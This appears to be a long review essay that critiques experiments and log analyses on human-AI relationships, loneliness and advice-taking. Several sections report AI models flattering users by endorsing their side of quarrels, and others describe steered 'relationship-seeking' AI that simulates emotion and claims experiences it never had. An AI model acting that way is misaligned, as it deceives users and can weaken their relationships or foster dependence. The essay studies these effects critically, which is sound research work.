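People can feel less lonely after a conversation without feeling close to the other party. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) measured closeness in 492 university students. Each student answered eight questions and, after each one, read an unseen partner's answer to the same question. The questions were small talk for some students and personal for others, such as one about their most treasured memory. The students then chose one of nine pairs of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

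The researchers used answers collected in advance instead of a live partner. Some came from people in a laboratory, and the rest came from PaLM 2, a Google language model asked to invent six students and answer as them.

In the first study, all the participants thought they were dealing with a person. Those who got personal questions felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real people (4.48 points versus 3.85). With small talk, participants felt closer to the real people (4.33 versus 3.82), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.091). The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and social life, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. This probably explains part of the AI's advantage, though the comparison rests on only six AI characters and six people. The real people had also been told to answer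 each question within 90 seconds and had not been asked to make friends, so someone who wanted to be liked might have done better.

In the second study, everyone got the personal questions, but some participants were told beforehand that their partner would be an AI. This label reduced average closeness across human and AI answers from 4.17 to 3.72. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The reported averages imply that the AI's advantage shrank from 0.63 points to about 0.05 under the AI label, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.155) and may be due to chance. People who knew they were reading an AI's answers still felt about one point closer to it by the end than at the start.

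The partner never responded to anything the participants wrote, which is odd for a study of relationships. The participants were in effect reading someone else's questionnaire. By the standards of relationship science they had no interaction, yet they felt closer to their partner. A live chatbot that asks follow-up questions might produce more closeness, or might reduce it by replying clumsily.

Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust through behaviour, in a game with real money. Nearly half the participants transferred the maximum amount to their partner, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the measure. We therefore know how close the participants said they felt, but not whether they treated an AI character differently from a person.

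### Following an AI's advice

Researchers can study actions by asking people what they intend to do, asking them later what they did, or watching them do it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used the first two methods. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Afterwards the participants rated their intention to follow the AI's advice, and two to three weeks later they reported whether they had followed it.

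Of the participants who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The researchers didn't observe what participants did, and some may have misremembered or wanted to seem like people who act on good advice. Even accurate reports wouldn't establish influence, because some participants might have done the same thing anyway. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed a second group with similar problems who received no advice, and to ask both groups about the same actions.

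The control group can't fill this gap, because its members got different advice. GPT-4o made suggestions even when people only wanted to talk about their hobbies, and 59.5% of the control group reported following them. Trying a new recipe is easier than confronting your boss, so it's unclear what the 16-point difference measures. The high figure for hobbies may also mean that many people say yes when asked whether they followed advice.

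A comparison within the advice groups is easier to interpret. Half of these participants, chosen at random, talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their demographic details and their answers to earlier questionnaires. Of these, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The two groups had similar problems and answered the same questions, so the 4-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much personalisation increased reported compliance. The effect is small, but companions that remember months of conversation have much more information about their users.

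People who said they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had followed it. They were no more cautious when the stakes were high, and over 60% reported following even the most consequential suggestions. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

The advice didn't make people happier than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared and both groups felt about the same as they had before the conversation. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau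 and colleagues suggest that motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

### Flattery and quarrels

An AI may tell someone who asks about a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the US to test the effects of such flattery.

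In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 7, those whose AI endorsed their behaviour rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those whose AI disapproved. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The other two experiments asked people to imagine a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger in these, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair.

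The smaller effects in the live chat are probably closer to those in everyday life, because people know more about their own quarrels than an AI does. But even these effects may overstate AI's influence on serious quarrels. In the study's preprint, also called *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts because they wanted participants whose minds could still change and did not want to distress anyone.

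Willingness to apologise is a stated intention. Cheng and colleagues also measured something closer to an observed action, because participants in the imagined quarrels wrote a message to the other person. Of those who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones. This is more convincing than a rating, since people had to find the words themselves, but apologising to an imaginary person has few consequences. The live-chat experiment doesn't show whether anyone went on to apologise to the person they had really quarrelled with.

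It's also unclear which AI influenced people. Every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the 0.49-point difference might mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and one may be hard to create, since they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The comparison is still useful to a company deciding how much its AI should flatter users, but not to someone deciding whether to consult an AI or take a night to think.

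Participants rated the flattering AI as better and more trustworthy, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Flattery may therefore encourage people to keep coming back to an AI, but this prediction rests on what participants said they would do, and a brief experiment can't check whether they returned.

### What participants think the experimenter wants

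People in an experiment often try to work out what it is about, and some then behave as they think the experimenter wants. Psychologists call the results "demand effects". Ventura and Köbis consider them a particular risk in short experiments with AI, because it is obvious that the AI is being studied.

Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects if the two groups can guess that different answers are expected of them. Suppose a researcher asks participants how lonely they are, has some talk to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes while the others do nothing, and then asks again. The chatbot group can guess that they are supposed to feel better, and the other group can guess the opposite. The gap between the groups may partly reflect participants giving the answers they think the researcher wants.

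De Freitas and colleagues made their purpose especially easy to guess by asking participants to predict how they would feel after the conversation. But participants reported more relief from the chatbot than they had predicted, so they weren't simply sticking to their predictions. In a later experiment, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation and again found that the chatbot helped. This removed one hint about the study's purpose, but participants could still have guessed it from talking to the chatbot.

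Demand effects are less of a problem when both groups get the same hints. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than a version from the previous August. Both versions argued openly for one side, and people answered the same questions after each. Participants who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have done so in both groups, so the 3.5-point difference would remain. For the same reason, the 4-point effect of personalised advice is more trustworthy than the finding that 75.6% reported following it. But comparing two AIs can't show how much difference using an AI makes compared with not using one.

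A participant who pretended to agree with GPT-4o out of politeness also has less reason to keep pretending a month later, so the 36% to 42% of the effect that remained is probably mostly real. The delay of two to three weeks in Luettgau and colleagues' study gives less assurance, because they asked people directly whether they had followed the advice. They warn that the same people may report both following it and feeling better because they believe the study expects this.

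Researchers can also hide the purpose of a study. Kleinert and colleagues told many participants that they were talking to a live human partner, and excluded six who doubted this. Hiding the purpose works less well with participants who knew they had an AI partner. Some may have felt closer to it than they admitted, because it seems silly to tell a researcher that you feel close to a machine.

### Does a closer bond give an AI more influence?

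Brief experiments can't measure some of the effects that Starke and colleagues worry about most, such as people dropping their friends or gradually handing over their decisions, because these take longer than a 15-minute conversation. They could still test whether people are easier to influence when they feel closer to an AI, by varying how close people feel to it while keeping its message the same.

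Cheng and colleagues did something close to this in one of their experiments with imagined quarrels. They gave 804 people either approval or disapproval, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The warm style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. In another experiment, they told some of 801 participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed person more, but flattery influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

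This is some evidence against the idea that an AI becomes more persuasive just by sounding friendly. It also shows that ratings of trust can be a poor measure of influence. But a warm tone in one message is very different from Abbey's relationship with Lucian, the companion she considers herself married to. She has a history with Lucian and might not want to disappoint it, whereas the participants had nothing to lose by ignoring a paragraph from a stranger.

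De Freitas and colleagues tested something closer to the bond itself by comparing an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard helped explain how much people's loneliness fell, more than the chatbot's conversational competence did. But the outcome measured was loneliness, and people who feel heard by a chatbot won't necessarily do what it tells them.

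Researchers could address the lack of history between participant and chatbot in a brief experiment by recruiting people who already have an AI companion. They could randomly assign Smith, for example, to receive a piece of advice either from his companion, Sol, or in identical words from an unfamiliar chatbot running on the same model, and then record whether he acts on it.

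## Randomised experiments lasting weeks

In spring 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues gave about 2,000 British adults an AI to talk to every weekday for four weeks. Some people got a warm, friendly AI and others a cold, formal one. After the first conversation, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm AI had fallen and ratings of the cold one had risen.

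A synthetic relationship is a continuing association, so an experiment has to follow it over time. The effects of novelty can wear off within weeks, while other effects, such as neglecting friends, may take at least that long to appear. Ventura and Köbis make the same argument from research on human relationships, where many effects are subtle and develop slowly.

### When the user and the AI adapt to each other

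Suppose that Nadia, the invented user who suspects her sister of avoiding her, writes gloomier messages to her AI companion over six weeks, and the companion's replies get gloomier too. The companion may have made her gloomier. Or she may have been getting gloomier anyway, and the companion followed because it stores notes about her and matches her tone. Or the November weather may have affected her mood and, through her messages, the companion's replies.

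Ventura and Köbis call this the reflection problem, a term from a 1993 paper by the economist Charles Manski on how groups influence their members. Randomly giving some people a companion and others none would show the companion's total effect, but not how much of it came from the companion adapting to the user.

The proposed remedy is to update the AI on set dates, rather than let it adapt continuously, and to randomise when each user gets each update. For example, the companions in group A might start using what they have learned about their users on day 14, while those in group B wait until day 28. Suppose gloom rises between those dates by 5 points in group A and 3 points in group B. The weather and the users' own troubles affect both groups equally on average, so the update accounts for the 2-point difference.

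This isolates the effect of the update, not of having a companion. The update also differs from person to person because the AI builds it from each user's messages. An average effect of 2 points could therefore combine a large effect on people who write gloomy messages with no effect on anyone else.

Researchers can only run these experiments with an AI they control, which is one reason Ventura and Köbis want them to build their own AI. A company can change its product halfway through a study without telling anyone.

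Ventura and Köbis also recommend experience sampling, in which people report their feelings, thoughts and behaviour during the day. People who fill in a questionnaire at the end of a month have to remember four weeks of loneliness, and one bad evening may distort their answers. If Nadia answers at noon, six and ten every day, researchers can see whether her mood improves after she talks to her companion and whether the improvement has gone by noon the next day. They can also combine her answers with logs of her conversations to check whether she talks to the companion more on days when she sees fewer people. These are still self-reports, and asking somebody three times a day whether she is lonely might make her dwell on it.

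### An AI with adjustable warmth

Kirk argued earlier that a bond with an AI counts as a relationship mainly if the user perceives it as one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, she and her colleagues varied how strongly an AI's behaviour encouraged that perception. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, simulates emotion, claims experiences it never had and shows an interest in the user. They fixed the strength of this behaviour for each participant, so the AI's warmth didn't adapt to the person, which avoids part of the reflection problem.

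They controlled the warmth with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. The researchers had language models write thousands of examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained a list of numbers, v, to shift the model's choice between the two. Adding v to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights, makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely. Subtracting v does the opposite. The calculation during a conversation is simple:

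steered activations = ordinary activations + λv

The dose is the multiplier λ, which the trial set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model behaves as usual. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the AI as relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while its replies stayed about equally coherent.

The researchers steered the model instead of giving it written instructions to be warm or cold, because a participant's requests might have overridden the instructions. They tested this with simulated users who told the model halfway through a conversation to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, although this test used stronger steering than the trial did.

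Besides changing warmth, steering raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but the warm AI probably flattered people more than the cold one did, and some of its effects may be due to flattery.

Kirk and colleagues also randomised what participants talked about and whether the AI had a memory. Half the participants talked about their health, careers, relationships and other personal matters, while the rest debated UK policy with an AI that argued for one side. Half had an AI that drew on summaries of their earlier conversations, and the others started afresh each day. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end.

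Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. People willing to talk to an AI every weekday may have liked AI more to begin with.

### Effects on thoughts, feelings and actions

The table groups the trial's main results into thoughts, feelings and actions, the three parts of the 2024 definition. It compares people with a warm AI (λ above 0) to people with a cold one (λ below 0), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

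| Part of the definition | Outcome | Warm AI minus cold AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Thoughts | Thinking that AI *seems* conscious | +11.0 |
| Thoughts | Believing that AI *is* conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |
| Feelings | Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Feelings | Liking the AI | +5.4 |
| Feelings | Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 |
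| Feelings | Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Actions | Reported reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Actions | Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Actions | Choosing to say goodbye to the AI | No significant difference |

The change in beliefs about consciousness is striking because the questions were about AI in general. Most participants still thought that AI isn't really conscious, but a month with one friendly model had made them less sure. A single session had no significant effect on this belief, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change what people think about AI as a whole. They may be right, but the people who had a single session answered the question a month later, so the study could have missed a change that lasted only a few days.

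People didn't find the warm AI more helpful than the cold one (a difference of 0.2 points). The warm AI put them in a slightly better mood after each conversation (by 2.5 points), but this benefit shrank over the month.

Participants' sadness when the week's conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm AI. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Over the study, they felt less and less connected to the AI and understood by it, especially if it was warm.

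The main action the trial observed was whether participants said goodbye to their AI. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and that they could either say goodbye or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% chose to do it. Those who did had also reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points against 36), which suggests that the goodbye reflects some attachment.

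Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm AI. They were also common with the coldest one, so the average goodbye rate wasn't significantly higher for warm AIs than for cold ones. Perhaps some people were curious how such a formal AI would respond. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest AI, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth.

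People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the result might be explained by attachment or by the difference between the two groups of volunteers.

A better test of influence on actions would be whether people give away money at an AI's suggestion. The researchers included weekly discussions about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity but are keeping those results for a separate paper.

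### More warmth isn't always better

The effects on engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship were all largest around λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the AI less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. An AI that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in the same way.

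The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as Llama with λ = 0.28. At the time of the study, commercial AI was therefore not far below the dose with the largest effects.

This pattern also makes the averages in the table harder to interpret. They combine λ = 0.5 with λ = 1, so they probably understate the effect of a moderately warm AI. And because the baseline is an AI made deliberately cold, they may overstate the effect of making an ordinary assistant slightly friendlier.

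Warm AI did not leave people measurably better or worse off than cold AI. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between warm and cold AI was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects of warmth over a month.

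People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have harmed anyone, because the people who had them ended up about as well as those who had a single session. The policy debaters did better than both groups, perhaps because arguing about UK policy is a good distraction. However, the comparison with the single-session group wasn't randomised.

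### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker may get little pleasure from the tenth cigarette of the day and still crave an eleventh. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in each participant. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging the person found the AI after each conversation, and wanting by how strongly the person agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

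| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0%, "dependency" | 18.1% |

Wanting the AI more while liking it less was more common among people with a warm AI. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm AI instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When people who discussed personal matters with a warm AI are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimate is one more person for every 11.

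The p-value for the first estimate (0.025) comes from a one-sided test for an increase. A test that also allowed for a decrease would have given a p-value of about 0.05, at the usual threshold, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The evidence for the second estimate is stronger (p = 0.002).

People who showed this pattern were not necessarily dependent on the AI. The published figures imply that it occurred in roughly 25% of people with a warm AI and 21% of people with a cold one. The cold AI was deliberately formal, people talked to it for a few minutes a day, and half of them discussed government policy, so it is hard to believe that a fifth of them were becoming dependent on it.

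The measure is also very easy to meet. A person whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their liking fell from 80 to 78 could count. Sadness rose for more than two-thirds of participants, mostly because of the final week, so many of the extra cases may be people for whom the warm AI's novelty had worn off. And a participant could be sorry the conversations were ending because the study paid £12 an hour.

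Critics of the term "AI addiction" ask for evidence of impaired control, distress and harm to daily life. The trial could hardly have shown impaired control, because the researchers decided when participants talked to the AI. It found no harm to health on average. The pattern might still be an early sign of dependence, and Kirk and colleagues call it a signal. They also suggest that "displacement" may describe the result better than "addiction", since the conversations took up time and brought no lasting benefit.

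### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations about whatever they wanted. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

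None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But participants could talk to ChatGPT for longer than the study required, and those who did had worse outcomes whatever condition they were in.

The trial can't show that heavy use made participants lonelier, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the amount of use. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also have more evenings free to talk to ChatGPT. OpenAI's analysis of its usage records has the same limitation, since those users also chose how much to talk.

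To find out whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign people at random to talk to a chatbot for either ten minutes or an hour a day. Many would ignore the instruction, but it would still be fair to compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other.

### Flattery, memory and word games

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial of flattery with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o in 12 sessions. The AI agreed with participants in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged those in the third. A fourth group had no AI. Many of the dilemmas involved a possibly unwise choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so agreeing with the user could do some harm.

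People with the flattering AI became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral AI, on a seven-point scale. The flattering AI's users were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 points), although they spent just as much time with others. The researchers suggest that the flattering AI made people feel nearly as understood as their friends did, so their friends seemed less impressive by comparison.

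These differences are between two AIs, so either AI could have caused them, as in the earlier flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The group with no AI can't serve as a baseline for the weekly answers because it answered only the first and last surveys and had no task in between.

The paper's title also combines findings from two experiments. The finding that human interaction feels more *effortful* comes from a separate study in which 592 people had one conversation with an AI and then predicted how a talk with a friend, relative or partner would go. People who had talked to the flattering AI expected to have to work slightly harder to be understood, but nobody checked whether they did.

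Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every session, so the AI could not draw on earlier conversations, yet people felt increasingly understood by both the flattering and the neutral version. *Tailored to you*, from Google DeepMind, reports a direct test of memory's effect, in which 992 people discussed their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier sessions, another to the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, and the third to neither. People felt closer to the AI with each session, and the increase was about the same for all three versions.

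Memory didn't have much effect in the four-week British trial either. Participants clearly noticed it, but it moved them 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend and had no detectable effect on liking or health. Warm AIs without a memory also seemed more personalised than cold ones without one. Users who remember last week's conversation may supply much of the continuity themselves. But the summaries covered only a few weeks, and memory may matter more in longer relationships.

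An AI that remembers its users may also change their behaviour in ways they don't notice. In the DeepMind trial, participants reported the same level of self-disclosure whichever version they had. But when the researchers counted the personal details in the messages, the number grew faster for people whose AI remembered them. This analysis was exploratory, though it fits Ventura and Köbis's prediction that records would show changes that users don't report.

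In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or, as a baseline, to play word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships compared with the games. Four weeks after the study, the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion.

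People who wanted more social connection tended to see the companion as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. The researchers had reason to expect this, since someone who treats a chatbot as a person may be practising habits they also use with people. But they didn't randomise how humanlike the companion seemed, and they relied on participants' own judgements of whether the companion had affected them.

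The British trial would also have benefited from a word-game group. If people playing a daily word game had also grown sadder about losing it while enjoying it less, "dependency" would seem the wrong word for what the AI users felt.

### Taking the AI away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants sent ChatGPT messages from any other device. The one-day group served as the control, because people who also have to give something up are less likely to guess what the researchers expect or to drop out.

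Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for two weeks. That group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Short daily surveys, a simple form of experience sampling, showed the gap in social contact widening over the two weeks. Time spent working, mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of the people had never used AI for social purposes. Some said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking their family for recipes. Under the 2024 definition, many of them were presumably in a synthetic relationship with ChatGPT, even if they thought of it as a tool. If the result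 is right, an AI can influence someone's social life even if they feel no bond with it.

The drop in loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among those who used it for more minutes a day. This is a reason to study established users, who may have arranged their lives around AI in ways that new users haven't.

There are several reasons for caution. People knew whether they had given up AI, and many would have guessed that doing so was supposed to be good for them. Those who complied for two weeks got an $80 bonus, which could itself have paid for some evenings out, while the control group got $5.71. The bonus may also explain why 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the others. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but the adjustment could only use what the researchers knew about the people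 who left.

Loneliness was still lower in the two-week group a fortnight after everyone could use AI again. Those participants said they were using AI less than the control group, but ChatGPT's usage data showed no significant difference between the groups. They may have kept some new social habits, or been inclined to describe the experiment as a success.

The study provides little evidence about people like Chris Smith, who proposed to his chatbot, Sol. Participants had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week, and Smith would probably refuse. If he accepted, he might be lonelier without Sol for the first fortnight, regardless of how Sol had affected his social life over the previous year.

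### Why the results differ

The trials seem to disagree about whether AI affects people's social lives, but they used different baselines.

| Trial | Length | Random comparison | Effect on loneliness or social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm AI or cold AI | No significant effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | No significant effect |
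| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | AI companion or word games | No overall effect |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Flattering AI or neutral AI | Less satisfaction, same time with others |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Less loneliness and more contact without AI |

If warm and cold AI both made people lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, a comparison of the two would show no difference in loneliness. The finding that warmth doesn't affect loneliness is therefore compatible with the finding that people are less lonely without AI.

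The companion trial did compare an AI with something else, but it was small. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect of giving up AI. The dose also differed, since participants in the companion trial added a daily chat, while the ChatGPT users gave up nearly all the AI they relied on.

Brief experiments find that chatbots reduce loneliness, probably because participants are asked about it soon after chatting. Someone who spends the evening talking to an AI may feel better that night than if they had done nothing, but may also have missed a chance to call a friend. Over two weeks, missing those calls could increase loneliness more than talking to the AI reduces it.

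The trials also differed in whether people felt understood by their AI. In the British trial they felt less and less understood, while in the flattery trial they felt more and more understood. The baseline can't explain this difference. One possible reason is that everyone in the flattery trial discussed personal dilemmas, whereas half the British participants debated policy. Sessions in the flattery trial also lasted at least seven turns, and people rated the AI after each session. The British participants didn't answer the question about feeling understood until the end of their first week, so the researchers would have missed any early rise like the one in the five-day DeepMind trial.

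None of the five trials in the table randomly assigned some participants to talk to a human instead of a chatbot. Li and colleagues made that comparison and found that texting a random stranger was better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot.

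## Records of real conversations and tests of AI behaviour

No experiment could have assigned Vera to fall in love with her calorie-counting assistant. But AI companies keep records of millions of conversations that people began for their own reasons. These records show what people and AI write to each other when no researcher has set the topic, though not what would have happened without the AI.

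### Sorting conversations without reading them

Reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive, so researchers write a question and have a language model answer it for each conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reproduces such questions. For one of them, the model chooses all that apply from a list of categories such as coaching and companionship. A conversation counts as companionship if the user seeks friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or emotional connection from the AI. The researchers see totals, and summaries of groups of similar conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

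OpenAI's questions are more specific. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 automated classifiers. Five detect broad themes in a conversation, such as loneliness or dependence. If one of these themes is present, related classifiers from the other 20 check for details, such as whether the AI called the user "honey" or "sweetie".

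Classifier errors distort results most when the category is rare. Suppose that 5,000 out of a million conversations are about companionship, and that a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 4,500 conversations correctly and 9,950 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the conversations it counted as companionship would be about something else.

| | Companionship | Everything else | Total |
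|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged as companionship | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |

The classifier would report a share of 1.4% when the true share is 0.5%, and more than two-thirds of the conversations it flagged would be about something else. In general:

measured share = hit rate × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

If the true share were 40%, the same classifier would flag 36.6% of conversations, and fewer than 2% of those flags would be wrong. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the first case has far more ordinary conversations that it could wrongly flag.

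Researchers could correct for this if they knew the false alarm rate precisely. Anthropic's human raters labelled 100 conversations, and the classifier agreed with them about the type of emotional conversation 84.3% of the time. That sample is too small to reliably distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. In the example, the reported figure would be 1.4% at the first rate and about 0.55% at the second. The raters also found some conversations hard to categorise, so not every disagreement was a classifier error.

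Long conversations give a classifier more chances to be wrong. OpenAI's more specific classifiers can check each message separately, and a single flagged message is enough to flag the conversation. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100 at random, it would flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100. Heavy users would then look more emotional than light users even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and in their main analysis of ChatGPT's records they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

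### How common are emotional conversations?

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and classified 2.9% as "affective". These were personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, including interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Most were about advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

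The 2.9% figure depends on which conversations Anthropic counted. It excluded conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as a story, and counted roleplay only if the user had sent at least four messages. It also left out requests for information, so a conversation in which someone asks Claude to explain her biopsy results wouldn't count, however emotional it was for her. In a separate check, 14% of the conversations that a classifier judged emotionally significant fell outside all the affective categories.

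The classifier made some mistakes. It was instructed not to count tasks such as writing case summaries as counselling, yet it included people drafting clinical documents in that category. One group of conversations it labelled romantic roleplay seems to have consisted of people asking for advice about their love lives. When a category makes up less than 0.1% of conversations, one mislabelled group could be a large part of it.

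In 2026 Anthropic studied a broader category, "personal guidance", in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. About 38,000 of 639,000 conversations qualified.

| What counts | Conversations with Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual roleplay | April 2025 | Under 0.1% |
| Companionship or roleplay | April 2025 | Under 0.5% |
| Any affective conversation | April 2025 | 2.9% |
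| Personal guidance | March and April 2026 | About 6% |

The rise from 2.9% to 6% doesn't show that emotional use doubled in a year, because the 6% includes requests for personal guidance that aren't affective, such as "Should I pay off my mortgage early?"

These figures don't measure how many people are in synthetic relationships. Such a relationship requires a continuing association, and a sample of single conversations doesn't show who came back. The sample also counts a year-long exchange with an AI husband the same as a question about a recipe, if each takes place in one conversation. The shares would presumably be much higher on an app like Replika, since Anthropic trains Claude to discourage sexual and romantic roleplay.

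Phang and colleagues show that emotional use of ChatGPT is spread unevenly among users, though they give no overall share. They ran their classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, concentrating on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most set off a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. A few people in the top tenth set it off in more than half, so an average across all users would describe neither group well.

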